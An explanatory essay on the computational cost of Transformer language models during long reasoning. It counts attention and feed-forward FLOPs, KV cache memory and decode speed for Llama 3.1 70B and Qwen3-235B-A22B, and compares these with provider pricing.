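# The computational cost of Transformers and why long reasoning strains it

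## What a Transformer computes to produce one token

A Transformer is a type of neural network that predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. A token is a unit of text about as long as a short word. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the design in 2017 for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use some version of it. A language model answers a question one token at a time, adding each token to the text and computing the next one from the longer text.

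Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of reasoning, before they answer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) compared leading reasoning models on four sets of competition maths problems and reported between 13,000 and 45,000 output tokens per problem. Coding takes more tokens. According to figures collected in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for fast text generation, GLM-5.3 uses about 50,000 tokens on a coding task at its "high" effort setting and about 75,000 at "max", which raises its score from 31.4% to 34.5%.

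A standard Transformer compares each new token with every earlier one, so later tokens take more computation than early ones, and the total number of comparisons in a chain of reasoning grows with the square of its length. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls this a "prohibitive bottleneck" for very long reasoning. Because the paper also presents DeepSeek-AI's own design for reducing that computation, the claim needs an independent count, starting with what the model computes for a single token.

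### Tokens, layers and width

A tokenizer, a small program that runs before the model, cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen3 models has 151,669 entries, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English text. At that rate, a reasoning chain of 30,000 tokens is about 118,000 characters, or some 20,000 words.

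The model represents each token as a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is the model width. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately. The model adds each part's output to its input (a residual connection) and also rescales the numbers to keep them in a stable range (normalisation). After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, and the software picks one entry as the next token.

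The arithmetic from here on uses two models with simple published dimensions. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 94 layers. Both are well behind the best systems of 2026, but the same method of counting applies to those systems.

### Attention

Inside each layer, the model multiplies a token's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of other tokens to decide how much each of them should count, and then mixes their values in those proportions. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote the whole operation as one formula:

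Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one row per token, and dₖ is the number of entries in a key. To score a query against a key, the model multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products (a dot product). It then divides each score by √dₖ. For each query, the softmax function raises the number e to each score and divides the results by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

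Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the query and key vectors, dₖ. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ. With 128 entries, as in Llama 3.1 70B, a typical score without the division would be about 11 in magnitude. Gaps that large between scores make softmax put almost all the weight on one token, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this made the gradients too small for effective training.

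In this example, a text has three tokens with two-dimensional vectors, and the third token has the query (1, 2). The keys and values below are made up.

| Token | Key | Value | Query · key | Divided by √2 | Weight after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (10, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.734 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 10) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.178 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (5, 5) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.088 |

Raising e to the first token's score, 2.83, gives 16.9, and the other two scores give 4.1 and 2.0. Dividing each result by their total, about 23.1, gives weights of 0.734, 0.178 and 0.088. The output is the weighted sum of the values, 0.734 × (10, 0) + 0.178 × (0, 10) + 0.088 × (5, 5) = (7.78, 2.22), which is close to the value of token 1. This step took three dot products and a sum over three values. It would take four dot products and a sum over four values for a fourth token, and 30,000 dot products and a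 sum over 30,000 values for the 30,000th.

Each layer performs attention many times in parallel, using different learned matrices each time, and each copy is called a head. Vaswani and colleagues used 8 heads with 64-entry keys in a model of width 512, joined the outputs end to end and passed them through one more matrix. They argued that a single head averages everything together, while several heads can draw on different positions for different purposes. Llama 3.1 70B has 64 heads in each of its 80 layers, so it compares each new token with the whole text so far 5,120 times. It keeps only 8 sets of keys and values per layer, and 8 query heads share each set, which saves storage but doesn't reduce the number of comparisons.

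The formula as written lets every token draw on every other, including later ones, which would ruin training. According to a comparison in ACM Queue, a model in training processes all positions of a text in parallel and learns to predict the next token at each of them. If position 5 could draw on token 6, the prediction there could simply copy the answer. The causal mask prevents this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. In the three-token example, token 1 then has one comparison, token 2 has two and token 3 has three, for a total of six instead of the nine in the full grid. For n tokens, the total is n(n + 1)/2.

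The mask also means that a token's vectors at every layer depend only on that token and the ones before it, so later tokens never change them.

### The feed-forward part and mixtures of experts

The feed-forward part takes one token's vector, widens it, applies a simple non-linear function and narrows it again. In the 2017 version:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Here x is the token's vector, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets. The original model expanded the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, then reduced it back to 512. Llama 3.1 70B expands it from 8,192 to 28,672 and reduces it again, with a somewhat different function in between. The formula uses no other token, so it takes the same amount of computation for the 30,000th token as for the tenth.

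It is also where most of a large model's parameters (its learned numbers) sit, and many recent models avoid using all of them for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many smaller feed-forward networks, the experts, and a router that scores them for each token and runs only the best few. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) gives the output of such a layer as

y = Σ gᵢ(h) Eᵢ(h), summed over the k experts with the highest scores,

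where h is the token's vector, Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(h) is the weight that the router gives it. The computation per token depends on k and not on the size of the whole pool, as *AIMER* (2026) notes.

Qwen3-235B-A22B has 128 experts per layer and runs 8 of them for each token. It uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters per token, or 9%. This is higher than the 6% of experts that run, because some parts of the model, such as the attention matrices, run for every token. If every layer has experts, these figures imply that the always-active parts hold about 8 billion parameters. Newer models are sparser. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token, about 3%.

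Routing in a mixture of experts reduces the computation that does not depend on sequence length. It does not reduce the comparisons between tokens, so attention makes up a larger share of what remains.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Language models generate text autoregressively, which means that each output token becomes part of the input for the next. In the notation of *PrefillShare* (2026), the probability of an output Y of T tokens, given a prompt X, is a product of one-token predictions:

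P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | X, y₁) × … × P(y_T | X, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The work falls into two phases. During prefill, the model processes the prompt. All the prompt tokens are available from the start, so the model can process them in parallel, either all at once or, as *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) describes, in chunks. Prefill ends with the first output token. During decode, the model produces the remaining tokens one by one, because it cannot process a token before generating it. A chain of reasoning is almost entirely decode work. In plain decoding, 30,000 tokens take 30,000 sequential passes through the model.

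Each pass needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. The causal mask keeps these from changing, so the software stores them in the KV cache. At each decode step, according to *DUAL-BLADE* (2026), the model loads all the stored pairs, computes attention for the current token and adds that token's key and value to the cache. The cache takes up memory, and rereading it for every token adds to the hardware's workload.

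Decoding without a cache would take far more computation. The online explainer *KV Cache* gives the example of a 1,000-token prompt and 100 output tokens. Without a cache, the model processes 1,000 tokens to produce the first output token, 1,001 to produce the second, and so on up to 1,099 for the last, for a total of about 105,000 token computations. With a cache, it processes each token once, 1,099 in all.

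For a 30,000-token chain after the same prompt, the model performs about 480 million token computations without a cache and 31,000 with one, a reduction by a factor of about 15,000. The model must still compare each new query with every stored key, which makes about 480 million comparisons over the whole chain in each head of each layer. Each comparison is one short dot product, whereas each token computation is a pass through all 80 layers.

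### Linear and quadratic growth

Doubling the length of a text doubles the total feed-forward computation (linear growth) and quadruples the number of attention comparisons (quadratic growth). The third column gives the number of comparisons in one head of one layer, under the causal mask.

| Sequence length | Feed-forward work (1,000 tokens = 1) | Comparisons | Comparisons (1,000 tokens = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
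| 1,000 | 1 | 500,500 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 2,001,000 | 4 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 8,002,000 | 16 |
| 8,000 | 8 | 32,004,000 | 64 |
| 16,000 | 16 | 128,008,000 | 256 |
| 32,000 | 32 | 512,016,000 | 1,023 |

Computer scientists write these rates as O(n) and O(n²). A quantity is O(n²) if, for large n, it stays below some fixed multiple of n². The notation omits the multiple, so it describes how fast the quantity grows but not how large it is at a given length.

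According to Machine Learning Mastery's *using a transformer model from training to inference*, the cache lowers the attention work of one decode step from O(n²) to O(n). Over a whole chain, the total then grows quadratically instead of cubically. The tutorial gives this total as O(P² + PG + G²) for a prompt of P tokens and an output of G tokens. With the causal mask, the three terms are about P²/2, PG and G²/2. For a 1,000-token question and a 30,000-token chain, they come to 0.5 million, 30 million and 450 million comparisons, so about 94% of the comparisons are between tokens the model wrote.

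Vaswani and colleagues, who invented the Transformer, reported that a self-attention layer takes O(n²·d) operations, where n is the length of the sequence and d is the width of the model. A recurrent layer, the older design that carries one running summary from token to token, takes O(n·d²). The ratio is n/d, so attention takes fewer operations when the sequence is shorter than the model is wide. They wrote that this was "most often the case" in machine translation, where each sequence was a sentence and their base model had a width of 512. For very long sequences, they suggested comparing each token with only r nearby tokens, which takes O(r·n·d) operations, and left the idea for later work.

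Chains of reasoning no longer meet that condition. Llama 3.1 70B has a width d of 8,192, and a 30,000-token chain is 3.7 times that long. DeepSeek-AI tested DeepSeek-V4 at maximum effort with room for 384,000 tokens. But model designers now rarely choose between attention and a recurrent layer of the 2017 kind, so it is more useful to compare attention with the rest of the Transformer. The online chapter *Attention Complexity* puts the point where attention overtakes the feed-forward work at roughly n = d. That rule ignores constant factors, which in Llama 3.1 70B push the crossover well past 8,192 tokens.

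## Counting operations by sequence length and model width

Counting FLOPs gives those constant factors. A FLOP is one floating-point addition or multiplication, so multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total takes two. Nearly all of a Transformer's arithmetic consists of these multiply-add pairs, which occur when it multiplies a token's vector by the learned weights and when attention compares the token with earlier ones.

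### The cost of the weights

When a model multiplies a vector by a weight matrix, it uses each weight once, in one multiplication and one addition. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for code, therefore counts 2N FLOPs for a matrix of N weights. Across all the matrices that a token passes through, the total is about 2P FLOPs, where P is the number of active parameters, those the model uses for that token.

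Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed how to estimate P from a model's shape. In the classic design, each layer has four attention matrices of size d × d: one each for queries, keys and values, and one that merges the heads. Together they hold 4d² weights. The feed-forward part has two matrices, from width d to 4d and back, which hold another 8d². A model with L layers then has

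P ≈ 12Ld²

parameters. The largest GPT-2 model had 48 layers and a width of 1,600, for which the formula gives 1.47 billion. Its actual size was about 1.5 billion.

Llama 3.1 70B departs from the classic design in two ways whose effects on the number of weights nearly cancel out. It has 8 sets of keys and values per layer, so its key and value matrices are an eighth of the usual size. Its feed-forward part has three matrices instead of two. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) puts the computation for the three-matrix version at 6df FLOPs per token, where f is the expanded width, compared with 4df for the two-matrix version. With the dimensions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, one layer has 151 million attention weights and 705 million feed-forward weights. The total of 856 million is 6% above the 12d² estimate.

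Eighty such layers hold 68.5 billion parameters. Two vocabulary tables, one that turns tokens into vectors and one that turns the last vector into scores, add about 1.05 billion each. The total is 70.55 billion, which matches the total *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) lists for the model. The model only looks up rows in the first table, which takes no arithmetic, so using the full total for P overstates the operation count by about 1.5%. With that total, the weights require 141 billion FLOPs per token.

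The 2P rule assumes that each active weight is used once per token, and a few recent models break that assumption. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of open models that runs to November 2026, Inkling 2 Mini sends each token through its middle 12 layers three times. It has 3.4 billion distinct active parameters but uses 5.4 billion weights per token, counting repeats, so its operation count per token is about twice the larger number.

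### The cost of the comparisons

In an attention head whose queries, keys and values have h entries each, scoring the new token's query against one stored key takes h multiplications and about h additions, or about 2h FLOPs. Multiplying the matching value by its weight and adding it to the output takes another 2h. Attention therefore takes about 4h FLOPs per head for each token already in the text.

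The number of heads times h is the attention width, written here as a. A layer spends 4a FLOPs on each token in the text. With n tokens and L layers, attention costs 4Lan, and the full cost of producing one token is

2P + 4Lan.

Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, each with 64 heads of 128 entries, so its attention width is 8,192. Each token already in the text adds 4 × 80 × 8,192 FLOPs, about 2.6 million, to the computation for the next token. The weights take 141 billion FLOPs per token, so attention requires as much computation only when the text is tens of thousands of tokens long.

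The formula leaves out the softmax. *Honey, I Shrunk the Language* (2023) counts it as three operations per score. With 128 entries per head, the dot product and the weighted sum take 512 operations per score, so the softmax would add about 0.6% to that.

Over a whole chain of n tokens, the n(n + 1)/2 comparisons come to about n²/2, so the total cost is

2Pn + 2Lan².

A prompt increases the computation needed for every later token. After a prompt of m tokens, generating a chain of g tokens takes 2Pg + 2La(2mg + g²) operations. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen et al., 2025), a study of how much computation long reasoning takes, uses the same expression with different symbols. For a 30,000-token chain, a 1,000-token prompt adds about 7% to the attention computation, so the examples below omit the prompt.

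### The crossover length

Attention costs as much as the weights for a single token when 4Lan equals 2P. Solving for n gives the crossover length:

n = P / (2La)

In a classic model, P is 12Ld² and the attention width equals the model width, so the crossover comes at n = 6d. The n = d rule of thumb is too low by a factor of six.

Kaplan and colleagues used a different threshold, treating the computation for attention as small when the model width d is greater than n/12, that is, when n is below 12d. Their formula for attention, 2Lan per token, is half the one above because it averages over all the tokens in a sequence, and the average token attends to only half of the sequence. *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) makes the same distinction, giving a threshold of n/12 for models of the GPT-2 type, which have a causal mask, and n/6 for models of the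 BERT type, in which every token attends to the whole text.

In a chain of reasoning, the token at position 6d, where d is the model width, takes as much computation in attention as in the weights. The totals for the whole chain only become equal at a length of 12d, because the earlier tokens needed less attention computation.

For Llama 3.1 70B, the crossover length is 70.55 billion / (2 × 80 × 8,192), or about 54,000 tokens. Summed over a whole chain, the two operation counts are equal at about 108,000 tokens.

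The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists 94 layers and 64 query heads for Qwen3-235B-A22B. If each head has 128 entries, the size *Positions Are Not Facts* lists for seven other Qwen3 models, the attention width is also 8,192. But the model has only 22 billion active parameters, so its crossover length is 22 billion / (2 × 94 × 8,192), or about 14,000 tokens.

The mixture of experts accounts for nearly all of this difference. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates active parameters by dividing the feed-forward parameters by the ratio of total experts to active experts, while leaving the attention parameters undivided. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, the ratio is 16, so each token uses only about 14 billion of the 227 billion expert parameters. If the model ran all its experts for every token, P would be 235 billion and the crossover would come at about 153,000 tokens.

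### The two examples worked out

The table gives the total FLOPs for chains of different lengths, without a prompt. The one-million-token row is hypothetical, since neither model supports texts that long.

| Chain length | Llama 3.1 70B: weights | Llama 3.1 70B: attention | Attention share | Qwen3-235B-A22B: weights | Qwen3-235B-A22B: attention | Attention share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹² | 1% | 4.4 × 10¹³ | 1.5 × 10¹² | 3% |
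| 10,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 8% | 4.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 26% |
| 30,000 | 4.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 22% | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 51% |
| 100,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 48% | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 78% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 90% | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 97% |

Attention is a small share of the arithmetic in Llama 3.1 70B at the sequence lengths that were normal when Meta released it in 2024, but about half the arithmetic in Qwen3-235B-A22B in ordinary use. NVIDIA's model card *qwen3-235b-a22b* recommends allowing 32,768 output tokens for most questions and 38,912 for very hard ones, both more than twice the crossover length.

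The mixture of experts also saves a smaller share of the arithmetic as the chain grows. Qwen3-235B-A22B has less than a third of Llama's active parameters, but it needs half as much arithmetic for a 30,000-token chain and nearly three quarters as much for a 100,000-token chain. Because it has more layers, its attention takes more arithmetic than Llama's at every length, and past about 420,000 tokens it would need more arithmetic in total.

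This weakens one conclusion of Prucs and colleagues, who compared 19 open models on maths and science questions. They found that mixture-of-experts models gave the best accuracy for a given number of FLOPs, and wrote that such models "decouple generation length from total FLOP consumption". However, both terms of the formula grow with length, and mixture-of-experts layers reduce only the linear one. The ranking may well hold at the lengths they tested, but extending it to much longer chains would be risky.

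Sadhukhan and colleagues give a much higher estimate for attention, at 10 to 1,000 times as many equivalent FLOPs as the weights once a chain passes 4,096 tokens. In arithmetic alone, attention over a 4,096-token chain takes Qwen3-235B-A22B only about a seventh as many FLOPs as the weights. Most of the gap comes from memory traffic, which they convert into equivalent FLOPs and add to the total for attention.

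Most of the large mixture-of-experts models in Raschka's catalogue activate between 3% and 10% of their parameters. MiniMax M2.7, released in March 2026, has 10 billion active parameters. All 62 of its layers use dense attention, which compares each token with all earlier ones. The catalogue doesn't list its attention width, but any value between 4,096 and 8,192 would put the crossover between about 10,000 and 20,000 tokens.

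When only some of a model's layers attend to the whole text, L in the attention term should count only those layers. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a 2026 successor to the example model, has 60 layers, and only every fourth uses full attention, according to Qwen's model card. Its crossover length is therefore about four times what it would be with full attention in every layer. The other 45 layers do a fixed amount of work per token, which belongs in the linear term.

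### Prefill and training

Prefill takes the same arithmetic as decode. A prompt of n tokens takes 2Pn + 2Lan² FLOPs, so Llama 3.1 70B uses about 2.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs to read a 100,000-token document and the same to write a chain of that length. Prefill saves just 1.5% because the model needs output scores only after the last prompt token.

Some recent designs use different numbers of active parameters per token in prefill and decode. Raschka lists an encoder-decoder model from September 2026 that uses 8 billion in prefill and 16 billion in decode. Counting operations for such a model requires a separate value of P for each phase.

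Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight to improve the predictions. It costs about twice as much as the forward pass. As *CWM* explains, the software has to compute one set of gradients for the weights and another for the inputs of each layer. A training step on one sequence of n tokens therefore costs three times as much as prefill:

6Pn + 6Lan²

Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The first term gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which matches the figure Meta reported. At the 8,000-token length Meta used for most of this training, attention would add only about 4%.

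NVIDIA's training page *qwen3 235b a22b* has a benchmark for the second term. In August 2026, NVIDIA trained Qwen3-235B-A22B on sequences of 4,096 tokens and recorded 1,300 trillion FLOPs and 8,784 tokens per second on each chip, or 1.48 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token. The formula gives 1.51 × 10¹¹, 2% more. Training software usually calculates its FLOP rate from a similar formula, so NVIDIA's figure is probably also a calculated count rather than a measurement. The agreement does show that NVIDIA counts only the comparisons that the causal mask allows, because counting the full grid would give 1.70 × 10¹¹.

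Attention takes up about 13% of the arithmetic in that benchmark. The last stage of Qwen3's pre-training used sequences of 32,768 tokens, and at that length the share rises to 53% if each sequence holds a single text. Developers who put several short texts into one sequence can avoid some of this arithmetic. Meta, for instance, used a mask that stops tokens from attending to other texts in the same sequence.

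Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train models to reason, takes more computation per chain because the model has to write each chain before it can learn from it. Writing the chain takes the equivalent of one forward pass and the training step takes the equivalent of three, so the total is about four times the arithmetic of generation alone. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) estimates the computation for this kind of training from the same two terms, and adds that of any separate models that score the chains.

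### Common mistakes in counting

Only one of the two terms in a Transformer's cost is quadratic in the sequence length n, although Transformers are commonly called quadratic. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (Saha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the cost of the standard method as proportional to layers × heads × n² × vector length, and notes that this does not include the feed-forward part. In Llama 3.1 70B, going from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens multiplies the total cost by 2.2, not by 4. Going from 500,000 to one million would multiply it by 3.6.

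Another error is forgetting that the causal mask removes half of the comparisons. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), a study of how to scale mixture-of-experts models, counts the full grid of comparisons, at 4n² times the model width for each layer. That is correct for software that computes every score and then discards the masked ones, but good implementations skip the masked scores. For a 100,000-token prompt in Llama 3.1 70B, counting the full grid raises the estimate from 2.7 × 10¹⁶ to 4.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs.

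Multiplying the last token's compute by the length of the chain produces the same overestimate. Token 100,000 takes about 4.0 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, but each earlier token takes fewer, so multiplying that figure by 100,000 overstates the total. Prucs and colleagues avoid this for the tokens that the model writes but use the full grid for the prompt. Using the full grid raises the attention count by only 0.1% for a 1,000-token question and a 30,000-token chain, but nearly doubles it for a long document and a short answer.

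Many formulas use the model width where they should use the attention width. The two were equal in the classic design and still are in Llama 3.1 70B, which makes the error easy to miss. Qwen3-30B-A3B has a model width of 2,048, but its 32 heads of 128 entries give it an attention width of 4,096. Prucs and colleagues define head size as the model width divided by the number of heads, which would give this model 64 entries per head and halve the estimated attention compute. With 3.35 billion active parameters and 48 layers, the model's crossover would then appear to be at 17,000 tokens instead of about 8,500.

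## Converting the count into memory, time and price

Dividing a FLOP count by a chip's speed gives the running time only if the data arrive as fast as the chip can process them. In decode they usually don't, because the processor has to read the weights and the KV cache from the memory beside it at every step, and its arithmetic units are idle for most of that time.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

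Engineers call the number of FLOPs a program performs per byte it reads from memory its arithmetic intensity. The roofline model uses this number to find the limit on speed. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the attainable speed as the smaller of two quantities, the chip's peak arithmetic speed and its memory bandwidth multiplied by the intensity. In terms of time, this becomes

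time = max(FLOPs / peak speed, bytes / bandwidth).

The model assumes that the chip reads and calculates at the same time, so only the slower activity counts.

NVIDIA's Rubin is a current GPU, and systems built around it brought in $20 billion in the quarter the company reported in November, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. For each chip, NVIDIA lists 288 GB of memory, a bandwidth of 19.2 TB per second and a peak of 4,000 trillion FLOPs per second in 16-bit numbers. Dividing the peak speed by the bandwidth gives 208 FLOPs per byte. If a program does fewer FLOPs for each byte it moves, memory bandwidth limits its speed. With 8-bit numbers, the peak rises to 17,500 trillion FLOPs per second and the threshold to about 910 FLOPs per byte.

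Decoding for a single user falls far below either threshold. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in two FLOPs per token, so the intensity is 1 FLOP per byte. The weights of Llama 3.1 70B take up 141 GB. For each token, a Rubin GPU needs 7.3 milliseconds to read them and 0.035 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, so even with an empty cache it can't produce more than about 136 tokens per second for that user.

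### The size of the cache

The KV cache of one text takes up

2 × L × k × h × w × n bytes,

where k is the number of sets of keys and values per layer, w is the number of bytes per entry, and L, h and n stand for layers, entries per key and tokens as before. The 2 is there because the cache holds both a key and a value. For Llama 3.1 70B in 16-bit numbers, one token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 kB. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gets the same figure. A 100,000-token text needs 33 GB. One million tokens would need 328 GB, more than the whole memory of a Rubin GPU.

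The cache grows linearly with the length of the chain, but the model rereads all of it for each new token, so the total traffic grows with the square of the length. Over a 100,000-token chain, the traffic is 327,680 × 100,000² / 2 bytes, or about 1.6 petabytes (1.6 million GB). A Rubin GPU takes 85 seconds to read that much and only about 3.3 seconds to do the attention arithmetic. The gap between reading time and arithmetic time is smaller than for the weights because 8 query heads share each set of keys and values, which raises the intensity of attention to 8 FLOPs per byte.

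For a single user, the weights still account for most of the memory traffic. Over the same 100,000 steps, the hardware reads 14 petabytes of weights, which takes about 12 minutes.

Small models have large caches for their size. Sadhukhan and colleagues report that Qwen3-0.6B's parameters take up 1.2 GB, but its cache for 32,000 tokens takes up 3.5 GB. Qwen3-32B has more than 50 times as many parameters, but its cache for the same number of tokens takes up only 8 GB. When they counted memory traffic as well as FLOPs, a 14-billion-parameter model was more efficient on competition maths problems than the 4- and 8-billion ones, even at accuracies below 40%. Counting FLOPs alone had made the small models look competitive. Their estimate adds reading time to arithmetic time instead of taking the larger, but this can at most double it and doesn't explain the result.

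### Sharing the weights among users

Providers avoid most of the 12 minutes by decoding for many users at once. The server puts one token from each of B requests into a batch, reads each weight once and applies it to all B tokens, so the weights yield B FLOPs per byte instead of 1. The caches offer no such saving. As imec's *What is your GPU* explains, every user brings a separate one, and the chip has to read them all. (Requests that begin with the same text can share that part.) One decode step with texts of n tokens therefore reads

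weights + B × n × cache bytes per token.

*Coverage-Verified Sparse Attention* (2026), which presents a method for reading only part of the cache, found that this sum was enough to predict its reported speedups for texts of about 8,000 tokens.

With Llama 3.1 70B and a batch of 32, reading the cache takes as long as reading the shared weights when each text is about 13,500 tokens long. Attention's FLOPs don't equal those of the rest of the model until 54,000 tokens, so an operator who counted only FLOPs would expect attention to matter at four times the length where it already accounts for half the reading time. Larger batches lower the length at which cache and weight reads are equal, which Singh puts at 427,000 tokens for a single user and 1,700 for a batch of 256.

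Singh also asks whether a big enough batch could make arithmetic the limit again. For a Llama model of this size at 128,000 tokens, the intensity of a whole decode step stays between 8 and 11.3 FLOPs per byte at any batch size above 8. By the same formula, on a Rubin GPU with 16-bit numbers, no batch size makes arithmetic the limit for text longer than about 2,150 tokens.

Attention during decode can be compute bound, so Singh's broader conclusion that decode is "memory bound everywhere that matters" goes too far. DeepSeek-V2 stores one compressed record of 576 numbers per token in each layer, shared by all 128 attention heads. Computing attention directly on these records takes about 240 FLOPs per byte of cache, which is above Rubin's 16-bit threshold.

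A mixture of experts needs larger batches to get the same benefit. To generate a token for one user, Qwen3-235B-A22B reads the 22 billion parameters that the token uses, or 44 GB. With 32 users, different tokens go to different experts. If the routing were random, the batch would use about 87% of the experts in each layer and read about 410 GB. The model stores 4 sets of keys and values per layer, or 193 kB of cache per token, so cache reads would match weight reads at about 67,000 tokens of context per user. With 256 users, the batch uses practically all the experts, and the two match at about 9,500 tokens per user.

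### When the cache fills the memory

The weights and all the caches have to fit into memory together. On one Rubin GPU, the weights of Llama 3.1 70B leave 147 GB free, enough for about 448,000 cached tokens. The operator can divide these tokens among many short texts or a few long ones. The table shows the largest batch for each length and the best speed the roofline allows. It ignores any other memory the software needs.

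| Tokens per text | Cache per user | Users that fit | Time per step | Tokens per second, all users | GPU time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.33 GB | 448 | 16.1 ms | 27,800 | 0.036 ms |
| 10,000 | 3.3 GB | 44 | 14.9 ms | 2,960 | 0.34 ms |
| 30,000 | 9.8 GB | 14 | 14.5 ms | 964 | 1.0 ms |
| 100,000 | 33 GB | 4 | 14.2 ms | 282 | 3.5 ms |

An operator pays for the GPU by the hour, so the last column is proportional to the cost of a token. It rises about tenfold between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, although the arithmetic per token rises only 2.4-fold, because the step time hardly changes while the number of users sharing a step falls from 44 to four. In the first row, the batch is so large that arithmetic takes slightly longer than reading from memory.

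The steps all take about 15 milliseconds because that is how long a Rubin GPU needs to read its whole memory once. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a blog post on the economics of inference, treats this as the natural pace of a server. A slower pace would gain nothing, since reading the same data twice for one token is useless. The post puts an economical batch at about 2,000 users per rack. A rack of this generation has 72 GPUs and 20.7 TB of memory, so each user could have about 10 GB. That is enough for 31,000 tokens with Llama 3.1 70B or 53,000 with Qwen3-235B-A22B. For longer texts, the operator would have to reduce the batch.

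Spreading one copy of the weights over more GPUs leaves more room on each for caches, but only up to a limit. If the weights took up no space, each GPU could hold 879,000 cached tokens of Llama 3.1 70B, about twice as many as now. Poor allocation can reduce capacity by a larger factor. Singh cites measurements in which servers that reserved space in advance wasted 60% to 80% of their cache memory. Allocating the space in small blocks, now the usual practice, cut the waste to below 4%.

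A small GPU can run out of memory during a single chain of reasoning. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems* that Qwen3-32B, with its weights reduced to 4 bits, crashes on a 24 GB GPU after about 24,000 generated tokens. This matches the arithmetic, since the weights take up about 16 GB and the cache about 6 GB, and the software needs some of the remaining 2 GB. The hardest problems need longer chains, which require either a larger GPU or a smaller cache, such as one that stores its numbers in fewer bits.

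### Why prefill has a different limit

During prefill, the chip reads a weight once and applies it to many tokens of the same prompt. A few hundred tokens are enough to pass Rubin's 16-bit threshold. Attention benefits too, because the chip can compare each loaded key with many queries. Prefill is therefore usually limited by arithmetic, and the quadratic term in the FLOP count adds directly to the waiting time.

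Singh calculates that an H100, a GPU NVIDIA launched in 2022, running at 70% of its peak speed would take 57 seconds to process a 128,000-token prompt for a Llama model of this size. A Rubin GPU would take about 14 seconds. Attention would account for 55% of the arithmetic.

Attention takes a larger share in models with few active parameters. NVIDIA's *Co-Designing Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Inference* (2026) reports that attention took 91% of a layer's prefill time at 128,000 tokens in DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with dense attention.

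A stored cache avoids this work when a later request begins with the same text. Singh estimates that a B200, a GPU from the generation before Rubin, needs 25 seconds to recompute the cache of a 128,000-token prompt. Copying the 42 GB cache from the server's ordinary memory takes 0.66 seconds.

### What providers charge

The prices below are in dollars per million tokens and come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's November 2026 price list. Cached input is text that the provider has already processed and stored.

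| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 |

For Claude 4.6 and all later models, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the same rate per token for a 900,000-token request as for a 9,000-token one. OpenAI has raised its rates in a single step. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI doubles the input and cache prices and multiplies the output price by 1.5 for the whole request once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. An earlier OpenAI price list had separate columns for short and long contexts. The November list does not, though OpenAI may still set conditions on the pages of individual models.

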